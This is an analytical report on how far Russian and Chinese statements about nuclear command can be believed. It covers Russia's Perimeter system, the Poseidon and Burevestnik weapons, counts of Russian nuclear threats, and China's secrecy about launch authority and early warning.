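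The most useful case is the bunker, which went on combat duty in 2023 if Andreyev is right. A government eager to advertise its system would announce such an event, but The Insider's account of the evidence includes no official announcement from that year, only a colonel's article two years later. Medvedev's hint, by contrast, came within a day of a personal insult and followed no known technical event. Explanations of the building work should also be checked against the dates. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian specialist whom Esina quotes, connects the work to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Those strikes came in 2025, after most of the recorded purchases, so they can explain only later work.

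In an interview outlining the ministry's plans, Krivoruchko named a new mobile command-rocket system, Sirena-M. New command rockets based on the Yars missile were due by 2025. Routine statements like these are probably the most informative that Russia makes, because they name a product and a deadline that someone can later check.

### How much the statements establish

There are good reasons to take Russian statements about Perimeter seriously. The system is real, the Soviet Union tested it without wanting to publicize it, and most of the speakers knew the subject. The command post Putin described matches a large construction project that Russia tried to hide. But there are also reasons to discount the statements. Serving officials have said almost nothing about the launch decision, and the bolder claims come from retired officers and an unsourced newspaper article. Medvedev's remark would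 have served its purpose equally well whatever the system can do.

Both arguments are correct, because they apply to different claims. There is strong evidence that a backup system exists, with command rockets, automated transmission to silo missiles, and a large new command bunker in the Urals. The evidence that the system stayed in service after 1991 is almost as strong, despite Timoshenko's claim about 1995. On these points, the official statements mostly confirm what treaty data, test flights and procurement records show on their own.

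It is plausible that the Soviet version of Perimeter required an officer to act, and that its designers wanted to spare their leaders a hurried decision. The modernised system plausibly has some kind of automatic mode, since an engineer who worked on it has said so in print. It is unknown whether that mode covers the decision to retaliate, who could switch it on, whether anyone could then stop it, and whether Russian commanders have ever left it on outside an exercise.

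## What do Russia's new weapons and nuclear threats show about the reliability of its words?

Two newer Russian weapons, the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon and the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik, are a better test of Moscow's word than Perimeter. Outsiders cannot examine Perimeter's software, but they can track a missile test or watch a submarine leave its shipyard. Russian leaders have made claims about both weapons for years, and by late 2026 outsiders could check some of those claims. Both weapons deliver warheads and play no part in command, so evidence about them does not show who decides on a launch.

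### From a television picture to sea trials

Poseidon became public in November 2015, when the Russian channel NTV, while covering a speech by Putin, apparently showed by mistake a document about a secret "multipurpose ocean system" called Status-6. According to Centrum.cz's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu*, a Czech news article, American intelligence agencies assume that the leak was deliberate. They may be right, since a leak lets a government advertise a weapon without openly threatening anyone. But the document could be accurate even if Russia planted it. Russia had ordered the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon, in 2012 and laid its keel in 2014. If the submarine was already meant for Poseidon then, Russia was paying for the programme well before the broadcast.

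On 1 March 2018 Putin presented several new strategic weapons in his annual address to parliament. According to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, he said Russia had developed a nuclear power unit small enough for a cruise missile, which would give the missile almost unlimited range. The Defence Ministry then let the public vote on the missile's name, and Burevestnik won.

American intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 tests of the missile by 2019, only two of them even partly successful, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*. In August 2019 an explosion at a test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom, and two more people died later.

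On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, told Putin that Russia had successfully completed Burevestnik's tests and that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. The two figures are at least consistent with each other, since they give an average of roughly 930 kilometres an hour, about the speed of an airliner. The Defence Ministry released no video of the flight. Focus.ua's *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника"* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight. Norway has no interest in making a Russian missile look good, so its confirmation is more credible than Gerasimov's claim. Also in October 2025, Putin told soldiers at a Moscow hospital that Russia had successfully tested Poseidon.

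In May 2026 Putin described work on both weapons as "in the final stage". A missile that has passed its tests can still need work before it enters service, but in August Russia seemed to be preparing to fly Burevestnik again. Both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record their flight data, had arrived at an airfield on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told The Insider that this might mean a new test (*Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026).

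Also in August, the Khabarovsk began sea trials in the White Sea, according to Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*. Moscow made no official announcement, as Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα* (2026) notes in its summary of a Telegraph article. The government had once shown this weapon on television, deliberately or not, but it did not publicise the trials, one of the programme's most important milestones.

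| Russian claim | Evidence from outside the Russian government |
|---|---|
| Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo | Strong, because it has built a submarine to carry it |
| Poseidon passed a test in October 2025 | Weak, and it rests mainly on Putin's statement |
| Burevestnik flew for 15 hours in October 2025 | Fairly good, if Norwegian intelligence confirmed the whole flight |
| Burevestnik's tests are complete | Doubtful, given the preparations of August 2026 |
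| No defence can stop these weapons | None |

### What hardware proves

Interviews, animations and leaked documents are easy to produce, so they are weak evidence that a weapons programme is real. The submarine Khabarovsk is stronger evidence. It displaces about 10,000 tonnes and took twelve years to get from keel-laying to the sea, and a government that only wanted to frighten people would hardly have built it. The failures of the Burevestnik missile are also good evidence, because Moscow had every reason to hide them and would not have sacrificed its own engineers to make a fake programme look real.

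For example, an analyst in 2018 might have thought it 50% likely that Poseidon was a serious programme. If she thinks Russia would be 20 times more likely to build a dedicated submarine for a serious programme than for a hoax, the submarine's sea trials raise her estimate to about 95%. They should hardly change her view of whether the torpedo can evade NATO's sensors, because Russia would have built the submarine whether its engineers had solved that problem or only hoped to.

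Very little about Poseidon's performance is public. Centrum.cz reports estimates of 2 to 100 megatons for its explosive power and 100 to 185 kilometres an hour for its speed. Putin says nobody can intercept it, but this has not been independently confirmed, according to Newsbomb's *Tο «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» με τις πυρηνικές τορπίλες Poseidon της Ρωσίας*. William Alberque, a former NATO arms-control official quoted by Gazzetta.gr, thinks part of the weapon's value lies in the uncertainty it creates. If he is right, Moscow has little reason to clarify what Poseidon can do.

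Russia seems to have exaggerated the performance of other weapons from the same period, which is a reason for caution about such claims. It called the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile, impossible to intercept. PRO TV Chișinău's *Armele nucleare cu care Putin amenința Occidentul, în impas* reports that Russia has since fired Kinzhals at Ukraine, which says it has shot some down. Ukraine has its own reasons to boast, but both sides agree that the missile exists and flies. Putin called the Sarmat, a new intercontinental missile, "invincible", but satellite images showed that four of its five tests had failed, including one in September 2024 that left a crater where the silo had been.

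UNN's *Russia may have secretly tested the "Sarmat" nuclear missile* (2026) counts two successful Sarmat tests, the second on 12 May 2026. This count fits with the first one if the first stops before that date, which would make two successes in six attempts. Analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London suspect a third success in autumn 2026 because they saw unusual activity around a silo, but the published images show no trace of a launch. Russia still plans to put the missile on combat duty by the end of the year. Deployment is weak evidence of reliability, because a government can deploy a missile it has barely tested.

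Across these weapons, Russian leaders mostly told the truth about whether a programme existed, but were much less reliable about how soon it would be ready or how well it would work. The 2018 address described real programmes, but anyone who believed all of it would have expected invincible weapons in service years ago. Khalin's statement that the Urals bunker can carry out an automatic retaliatory strike is also a claim about how well a system works, and no outsider has seen a test of it.

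### Steering a torpedo and deciding to launch it

Journalists often call Poseidon autonomous because it would travel to its target without a crew. Honrada (2026) reports in Asia Times a suggestion by another writer, Thomas Siu, that the torpedo could become a semi-autonomous part of Perimeter. A reader could easily conclude from this that Russia has built a weapon that decides by itself to start a nuclear war.

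Poseidon's guidance is separate from the decision to launch it, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If a submarine crew releases Poseidon on orders from Moscow, people have decided to use a nuclear weapon, however the torpedo then finds its way. If Perimeter ordered the release with nobody acting, a machine would have made the decision, but that machine would be Perimeter's command equipment, not the torpedo. A torpedo that could only travel in a straight line would be just as dangerous in that case. Every ballistic missile also steers itself after launch, and nobody takes this as evidence about who launched it.

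Poseidon would take much longer to arrive than a ballistic missile. At the speeds Centrum.cz gives, it would need two to four days to travel its reported range of 10,000 kilometres. Leaders might change their minds in that time, so it matters whether a deep-running torpedo could receive an order to turn back.

Alberque notes that a vehicle like Poseidon could in theory stay at sea for a long time. If Russia sent one out to wait before anyone had decided to attack, something would later have to trigger the attack. People would still make the decision if the trigger were a signal from Moscow, but a rule in the torpedo's software, such as attacking after a month without contact, would automate it. No public evidence shows that Russia has written such a rule, and the word "autonomous" isn't evidence that it has.

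### How many threats has Russia made?

Russian leaders have also talked often about nuclear weapons since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but counts of their threats vary widely. The American broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 up to December 2024. Schneider's *How Russian Coercion Diminished Deterrence* cites a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that found more than 200 in 2022 and 2023 alone. But Perkovich's Carnegie Endowment paper, *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (2026), finds only one serious threat in almost three years.

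The fullest record comes from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) and the Peace Research Center Prague. Horovitz and Smetana's team collected nuclear-related statements and actions from autumn 2021 to January 2025 and sorted them into eight categories each for Russia and the West (*Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, 2026). The Prague center puts the total at 452.

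| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of America | Russian "nuclear threats" | February 2022 to December 2024 | 135 |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies, as Schneider reports it | Russian threats of nuclear use | 2022 to 2023 | Over 200 |
| Horovitz and Smetana | Nuclear signals from Russia and the West | Autumn 2021 to January 2025 | 452 |
| Perkovich | Serious Russian threats | February 2022 to the end of 2024 | 1 |

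Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The German and Czech index counts new conditional threats, in which a Russian official names a line and says what will happen if someone crosses it. But it also counts statements that quote existing doctrine, blame NATO or try to calm things down, so its total includes a Russian official saying that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. Most of the Russian signals warn that the war could escalate out of control, without saying that Russia would use a nuclear weapon, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025).

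Horovitz and Smetana acknowledge their index's limits. They selected what they thought relevant, used judgment in coding it, and left out secret intelligence and private messages unless journalists later revealed them. The index also treats Russia as a single speaker, although a president has more control over nuclear weapons than a television guest does. It may rise because officials are talking more, even if the danger hasn't changed.

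Perkovich deals with this by judging each episode separately. He distinguishes allusions, which remind people of nuclear weapons, from expressed threats. He also distinguishes gestures, which governments want others to see, from real preparations. To judge a statement, he asks whether the speaker can order a launch, whether there is a clear demand, whether the country's losses meet its stated criteria for nuclear use, and whether it would have to act soon. Medvedev's "dead hand" post fails the first test. So does a warning from Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Protothema's *Ο αρχικατάσκοπος του Πούτιν στέλνει πυρηνικές απειλές στη Δύση* (2026) reports that he said on 30 November 2026 that Moscow would "stop at nothing" if it faced a mortal threat.

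To judge how alarming an action is, Perkovich asks whether the government kept it secret and hard to detect, whether it is rare, whether it involves the weapons themselves, and whether it fits an attack better than an effort to protect the forces. By these tests, warheads quietly leaving storage are more alarming than a filmed missile launch. But a government may succeed in hiding its preparations, so seeing none is only partly reassuring.

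The timing of public displays can also mislead. Russia tested the Sarmat on 12 May 2026, three days after the threat of Ukrainian drones had forced it to hold its Victory Day parade without military vehicles. Matlé and Rácz (2026), in *Russia’s Nuclear Signaling in 2026 and Implications for European Security*, point out that preparations were visible in March and that Russia had issued warnings to pilots in mid-April, before the humiliation that the test seemed to answer. They think the signal was in how the Kremlin used the test, when it published a conversation in which Putin praised Russia's nuclear forces.

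Matlé and Rácz also treat the nuclear exercise of 19 to 21 May as a reaction, because it began two days after hundreds of Ukrainian drones attacked Moscow. Russia said it involved 64,000 soldiers, 140 aircraft and 13 submarines. An exercise that large is hard to organise in two days, so Russia may have planned much of it earlier too. Matlé and Rácz think the exercise was unlikely to be cover for a nuclear attack on Ukraine, partly because Russia had not pulled its troops back from the front.

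### Autumn 2022

The one threat Perkovich takes seriously came on 21 September 2022, when Ukrainian forces were routing the Russian army. Putin said Russia would use every weapon available to defend its territory, and added, "This is not a bluff." American intelligence agencies secretly told President Biden that there was up to a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if the front collapsed and its control of Crimea was in doubt. Perkovich takes this figure from a book by the journalist Bob Woodward.

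The assessment relied partly on intercepted military communications that remain secret. Perkovich says he has heard only vague references to activity that might have prepared short-range nuclear weapons for use. In almost every other case, Western governments announced that they saw no preparations. An outsider with only Putin's words therefore could not have confidently distinguished this episode from many others. A month later Putin played the episode down, saying that Russia had only hinted in response to Western statements, but by then he had good reason to calm a worried audience.

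### Theatre or restraint?

Many writers regard Russia's nuclear language as mostly theatre. *Nuclear Talk Versus Nuclear Walk* recommends that NATO treat the threats as empty. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that the displays of Burevestnik, Poseidon and Sarmat exposed a gap between Russia's propaganda and its capabilities. The record gives this view some support. Western countries kept sending more powerful weapons to Ukraine despite repeated warnings, and actions that once seemed escalatory became routine, as ICDS's *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026) observes.

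But empty threats can still work. Desyatnikov grants that Russia's strategy constrained American policy under Biden. Schneider recalls that Biden rejected a Polish offer to help transfer Soviet-era aircraft to Ukraine, saying it meant "World War III". Re: Russia (2024), an analysis site, argues that Western caution gave Putin time to rebuild his army. Governments also raised military aid in small steps to limit the risk of escalation, according to *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine*.

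One of these views is about whether Putin meant his threats, and the other is about what they achieved. In *Russia's catch-all nuclear rhetoric in its war against Ukraine*, Horovitz and Arndt (2022) concluded that Russia had deterred NATO from entering the war but had been rather unsuccessful in discouraging aid and sanctions. That seems the most convincing account, though even the success is hard to attribute to the threats. NATO governments might well have stayed out of a war with a country that has thousands of nuclear warheads if Putin had never mentioned them.

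*Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (Fink, Rosa-Hernandez and Overfield, 2024), a study for the American research organisation CNA, examined what senior Russian officials, analysts in military institutes and civilian experts had written or said about Russia's nuclear threats. All three groups generally agreed that the threats had not achieved everything Russia wanted. Many analysts proposed stronger measures, such as nuclear tests, more exercises or a revised doctrine. Most officials, including Putin, rejected lowering the threshold for nuclear use, but Russia's deployment of nuclear weapons to Belarus made their assurances less believable.

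This evidence is useful because Russians were partly arguing with each other, but the study relies on public Russian texts, and Fink and colleagues say that the civilian experts have questionable influence on the Kremlin. The writers also knew that foreigners would read them, and publicly arguing that Russia must do something more frightening is itself somewhat threatening. Military analysts who want new missions for nuclear forces have a further reason to call the existing threats weak. The writers also set a high standard for success, judging that the threats had failed because they did not end Western aid entirely. A threat that delayed a shipment of missiles by a year would fail by that standard but still help the Russian army.

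### Why an unfulfilled threat may have been sincere

Russia has used no nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but that doesn't prove that every threat was a bluff. Most threats are conditional. If a government threatens to act when someone crosses a line, and nobody crosses it, observers can't tell from its restraint whether it would have acted.

The threat of September 2022 is harder to judge because its condition was vague. At the end of that month Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, and on 1 October Ukrainian troops retook the town of Lyman in one of them. If Putin meant that any attack on land he called Russian would bring a nuclear response, the threat proved false within days. But the American estimate concerned a collapse of the front that endangered Crimea, which never happened. Russian troops withdrew from the city of Kherson in November without a general rout. Putin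 may also have meant the threat in September and changed his mind after Western governments warned him of the consequences.

When a threat carries only a risk of nuclear use, a single crossing without a nuclear response is weak evidence that the threat was empty. Suppose an analyst thinks it 50% likely that crossing a Russian line would carry a 10% chance of nuclear use, and 50% likely that the threat is empty. Ukraine's allies then cross the line, and Russia does not use nuclear weapons. The probability of that outcome was 0.9 if the threat was real and 1 if it was empty, so her estimate that it was real falls only to about 47%. After ten such crossings it would fall to about 26%, provided that each was a separate test of the same threat.

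Repeated crossings of Russia's red lines are therefore evidence that it was bluffing, but weaker evidence than the long lists of ignored red lines suggest. Many of the warnings in the German and Czech index don't specify a red line. If an official says that Western policy could lead to catastrophe, but not when or after which weapons delivery, nothing short of the end of the war could show that he was wrong.

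## Why does China say so little about its nuclear command, and what can be inferred from its silence?

China makes very few public statements about nuclear weapons, unlike Russia, which makes many. Apart from a defence white paper every few years, it publishes almost no official documents on nuclear strategy, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body. Analysts in Japan therefore rely mainly on SIPRI and American estimates. In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in about 20 years. Its nuclear policy section describes the chain of command in one sentence: command is "highly centralized", and units follow the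 Central Military Commission's orders exactly. The section does not explain what would happen if an attack killed the commission's members.

### How doubt can protect a small force

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Under this no-first-use policy, it has to be able to retaliate after an attack, but for most of its nuclear history it had few weapons. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang (2013) argues that such a small force can still deter because of "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker cannot be confident of destroying every weapon before China fires one back.

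Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros call China's nuclear strategy assured retaliation, while Li Bin thinks China mainly wants to resist coercion. Wu objects that retaliation is assured only if some weapons would survive a surprise attack on forces at their normal readiness. He lists four ways to achieve this, none of which China was using in 2013: building a very large arsenal, keeping a very quiet submarine always at sea, launching silo missiles on warning, or moving mobile missiles around constantly and at random. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu later modelled Chinese nuclear exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1984 and with the United States in 2000 and 2010, and concluded that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" throughout.

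Concealment makes a first strike riskier for the attacker, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attacker knows where a country keeps 20 missiles and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%, leaving an 18% risk that at least one survives. If the attacker also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that another missile is hidden elsewhere, the risk rises to about 39%.

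The attacker can also strike the command network. If he thinks he has an even chance of cutting it, his risk of retaliation falls from 39% to about 19%. A map of the command posts could therefore be more useful to him than a map of the silos, because it might let him disable missiles he had never located. On this argument, China has even more reason to hide its command arrangements than its weapons.

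It is harder to say how much doubt is enough to deter an attack. Wu quotes Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, who thought American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter the Russians. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw China's early weapons programme, wanted only "the rudimentary means of counter strike". But the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear weapons during a border conflict in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test.

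According to Wu, the Americans and Soviets did not begin to believe that China could retaliate until it deployed DF-3 intermediate-range missiles, in the mid-1970s. China's own leaders took longer to gain confidence because they knew the missile force could not yet launch by itself. Chinese strategists and officers generally date that ability to 1984, according to Cunningham. For perhaps a decade, foreign governments seem to have believed in a capability that China's leaders doubted. Foreign intelligence agencies could detect the missiles but could not easily learn whether the command system worked, and Wu thinks an adversary in that position will probably assume the worst. This is one scholar's reading of what leaders believed, but it suggests that silence about command once hid a serious weakness.

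No first use also affects how quickly China needs to act. The Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) describes a tradition of delayed retaliation, in which China might wait days or weeks after a nuclear attack before responding. Leaders could use that time to confirm who had attacked and choose a response. A government prepared to wait a week does not need software that decides in minutes, but its command system must still work after that week. As a backup, Cunningham writes, an officer may deliver the order in person to a missile unit that has lost all its communications.

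### What outsiders know about the command system

The most detailed public account is still Cunningham's, from 2019. The automated network she describes began with a decision in the 1970s to develop such a system in the missile force and later extend it to the rest of the military. Engineers initially struggled with unreliable computers and with entering Chinese characters. During a test launch in October 1985, a microcomputer transmitted the commander's spoken instructions to those who had to carry them out.

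Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, treats "command automation" as roughly the Chinese equivalent of C4ISR, a Western military acronym for the networks that handle command, communications and intelligence. A Chinese reference work she quotes lists personnel, as well as equipment and software, among the parts of a "military command automation system". A report that China has "automated" its nuclear command could therefore be a correct translation of a Chinese phrase about sending messages.

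China also began building a system to detect nuclear explosions in 1974, and during the 1980s it linked the reporting centres to the Central Military Commission. So it has long had both blast detectors and an automated network for orders, two of the elements that Soviet engineers combined in Perimeter. There is no public evidence that China has connected them so that an explosion would release a launch order. Any country that plans to retaliate after being hit needs to detect explosions and transmit orders, so the fact that China can do both is almost no evidence that it has a system like Perimeter.

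The way China stores its warheads is better evidence of human control. Cunningham reports that in peacetime it keeps them apart from their missiles, in a central depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province. They leave the depot only when the top leaders raise the alert level. Wu's sources describe soldiers practising how to attach warheads quickly at launch sites. As long as the warheads are stored this way, no computer can launch a nuclear missile by itself, because people must first fetch the warhead and attach it. Separate storage also makes the force more vulnerable, and accepting that risk to keep control is more convincing than a promise. But storage prevents automatic launch only until a crisis, when crews would attach the warheads.

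Even basic facts remain uncertain, such as whether China's nuclear weapons have technical controls that prevent unauthorised use. In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with such controls and did not get it. Cunningham thinks China probably has them anyway, developed either alone or with Russian help. Kania, writing in the same year as Cunningham, found no definitive evidence that China uses the coded locks known as permissive action links.

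Much of what outsiders know comes from military textbooks, and scholars disagree about how far to trust them. Wu complains that Western experts treat whatever a Chinese officer publishes as official policy, when it may be only his own opinion. One of the main texts, *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* (2004), is classified "secret", but several American university libraries hold it. According to Wu, one American analyst called the book strategic deception because it matched Beijing's public policy so closely. That seems unlikely, because officers had to learn from the manual and misleading them about their own procedures would be dangerous. The book is good evidence of how the missile force trained around 2004, but much weaker evidence of what leaders would do in a war.

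### Early warning and the pressure to decide faster

Most of the new evidence since 2019 concerns early warning, but the idea of launching on warning is older. In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, scholars at the army's Academy of Military Science wrote that "when the conditions are ripe and necessary" China could fire after confirming an enemy launch but before the warheads landed. They argued that this would be consistent with China's no-first-use policy, because the enemy would have fired first. Other Chinese strategists dispute this argument. A 2015 National Defense University textbook, which Kania quotes, called for keeping missile units always on high alert.

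Official language has been vaguer. In its defence white papers of 2015 and 2019, the government promised to improve early warning. In the 2025 paper, it lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is improving. A rapid response could mean firing before the enemy's missiles land or driving launchers out of their tunnels quickly afterwards.

In 2019 Cunningham thought China was about a decade away from being able to launch on warning. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) suggests faster progress towards what it calls an "early warning counterstrike". Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the warning. In December 2024 China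 fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, and it has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles of the DF-31 family.

If a missile takes 30 minutes to reach China, an alert after four minutes leaves 26 minutes to confirm the attack, reach the leaders, make a decision and launch. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave much less time. The Carnegie paper estimates that the leaders would have only several minutes, and warns that retaliation could become "an almost automatic knee-jerk reaction". The launch would not strictly be automatic, because a leader would still make the decision, but a leader who has time only to approve what the sensors report may do little to prevent a mistake.

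The Pentagon qualifies most of these claims with "probably" or "likely", and the American armed forces have an interest in describing a serious threat. Little can be inferred from what the Pentagon left out of its 2025 report. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the nuclear section is shorter than before because the format now concentrates on newer information. China has done little to correct the Pentagon's account. When reporters asked about the loaded silos, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of creating a pretext to upgrade its own arsenal and did not directly address the details, according to The Edge Singapore.

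Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that China's sensors and command chain reveal more about its changing doctrine than its growing number of warheads does. That is reasonable, but outsiders can observe the sensors much better than the command chain. The launches of December 2024 suggest that China can fire several silo missiles quickly once an order arrives, whether a person or a machine sends it. The Carnegie paper also mentions uses for early warning besides rapid launch, including moving nuclear weapons out of danger and, eventually, intercepting incoming missiles.

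Knowing whether the missiles in the silos carry warheads in peacetime would be more revealing. China could launch those missiles on warning of a surprise attack only if the warheads were already fitted, but fitting them would remove, for that part of its force, the physical barrier that currently provides the best evidence of human control.

China's worries about early warning may also encourage it to automate detection and assessment. Kania finds that Chinese strategists are particularly concerned about missing a real attack, and that the Chinese military seems to have less experience with false alarms than the American and Russian forces. Planners with that concern will want more sensors and faster software to combine the sensor data. Kania discusses artificial intelligence for early warning and for advising commanders as something China might adopt, but she does not claim that China has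 adopted it for nuclear command.

### Other reasons for silence

Protecting the force is a good reason for secrecy, but there are at least four others. China may want to hide weak sensors or unreliable communications. It may want to keep its options open while the force changes. The Communist Party and the army may be secretive by habit. Or the people in charge may not agree about what the command system should do.

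| Reason for silence | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the force | Secrecy about locations and links, easing as the force becomes harder to destroy | Fits the secrecy, but there is little sign of easing |
| Hiding weaknesses | Most secrecy about the worst parts, then publicity once they work | A state company exhibited early-warning systems in 2018, with few technical details |
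| Keeping options open | Official wording that fits several policies | "Rapid response" |
| Habitual secrecy | Silence even about harmless matters | China mentions "strict laws" on nuclear safety, but Cunningham found the legal framework for nuclear command unknown |
| Internal disagreement | Conflicting texts from experts and vague statements from leaders | The argument over launch on warning |

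If China stayed silent about nuclear command only because its force was small, it should have become somewhat more open as its arsenal grew. Wu put the arsenal at about 240 warheads in 2013, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production. China has not become more open about command, which counts a little against the simplest version of this explanation. But a larger arsenal does not bring a matching increase in leaders or national command centres, so China could still fear decapitation, especially if it thinks American weapons are improving.

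Some evidence suggests that China is hiding weaknesses. The Pentagon reports that Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has removed two commanders of the missile force, now called the Rocket Force, along with other senior officers, and may have made the leadership doubt the force's readiness. Cunningham cites media reports that some units postponed exercises until they had their best people or ideal weather. Leaders in Beijing may therefore overestimate how well their forces work, and may say little partly because they lack accurate information.

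Internal disagreement is another plausible reason for China's silence. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) described several Chinese schools of thought on nuclear doctrine, ranging from pure self-defence to limited deterrence. But official language would be vague whether leaders disagreed or had agreed to stay flexible, and outsiders could not tell which without records of their discussions. Several of these reasons probably apply at once.

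Which explanation is right hardly matters to the question of automation. All five reasons for keeping quiet could apply to a government that had built automatic retaliation or to one that required Xi's personal approval for every launch. By the earlier calculation, China's silence therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether it has automated retaliation.

Nor is China's failure to boast of an automatic system much evidence that it lacks one, since the Soviet Union kept quiet about Perimeter.

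Claims that China is automating launch, or that it keeps tight human control, need evidence other than its silence. More of the current evidence supports human control. Chinese leaders have repeatedly chosen control over survivability, they store warheads separately from missiles, and Cunningham found no sign that they had delegated launch authority. Kania thinks it very likely that only Xi could authorise a nuclear attack. However, most of this evidence dates from 2019 or earlier, before China loaded its new silos, and it describes peacetime better than war.

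### Missiles on parade, command out of sight

China is much more open about its missiles than about its nuclear command. At a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, it displayed the DF-61, an intercontinental missile pictured in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. It introduced the DF-31 at a parade in 1999 and the DF-41 at another in 2019, according to *Behind successful SLBM test, a look at China's decades-long nuclear missile journey* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

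China also publicises tests. In September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such launch into the open ocean since 1980. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, and the state news agency reported it 59 minutes later. *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (Guo and Liang, 2026) quotes a Chinese military expert who believes the missile was a type shown at the 2025 parade. In October 2026 the state broadcaster's *PLA Rocket Force conducts unannounced combat launch exercise* (CGTN, 2026) publicised an exercise deep in the mountains.

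China's practice of showing its missiles while hiding its command system is consistent, and it fits Green and Long's argument about capabilities that depend on secrecy. Details of the command system might help a rival find a missile or stop the order to launch it, while a test only persuades him that a surviving missile could reach him.

The submarine test shows how little a display reveals about command. An order presumably reached the crew, but in peacetime and with no enemy interfering, so outsiders learned nothing about what the crew would do if Beijing stopped communicating during a war. That problem is difficult for China because no officer can carry an order by hand to a submerged submarine. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist whom Cunningham cites, points to Chinese research on extremely low-frequency radio, aircraft and satellites as additional ways to reach submarines. The difficulty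 might lead China to delegate launch authority at sea or to write an automatic rule, though nobody has shown that it has done either.

Silence could also hide more restraint than outsiders expect. The Carnegie paper proposes that Chinese submarines could patrol in peacetime without missiles or warheads on board. They would deter just as well, as long as no enemy could tell whether they were armed. An analyst who took secrecy about the patrols as a sign of high readiness would then be wrong, because the secrecy would be concealing low readiness.

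Chinese officials regard what they do disclose as openness. After the July test, Defence Ministry spokesman Chen Xi said that China's advance notice to other countries showed the "openness and transparency" of its armed forces, according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026). The Indonesian report *China Uji Coba Rudal Nuklir dari Kapal Selam, AS hingga Australia Panik* (Okezone, 2026) recounts that the United States called China's build-up rapid and opaque, and that Australia's foreign minister also complained of a lack of transparency. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman urged other countries not to make too much of the test.

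China and the United States mean different things by transparency. The Chinese government argues in its 2025 white paper that transparency about "intentions and policies" matters most, and that its no-first-use pledge is the most practical form of it. Intentions, however, are the hardest thing for outsiders to check. Washington wants numbers, locations and plans. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* notes that the white paper avoids commitments on transparency and on limits to the size of the force. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks that detailed transparency was never likely.

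### Does openness favour the stronger side?

China maintains that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security, because openness helps the side with more weapons. Wu compares China with the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed in their arms-control treaties to exchange the coordinates of their missile sites. Each had so many weapons that the other could not expect to destroy them all. If a country with a few dozen long-range missiles published the same information, it would be giving a stronger rival a list of targets.

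Wu also thinks uncertainty benefits both sides. Each will tend to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate while knowing the limits of its own, so both should be cautious.

This argument is strong for the locations of command posts and the routes that orders take, but weaker for a rule such as "a person must authorise every launch", because disclosing the rule would not reveal a target to an attacker. China accepted a similar principle in a 2024 statement by Presidents Xi and Biden. It would be harder for China to prove that it follows the principle without exposing details it wants to protect.

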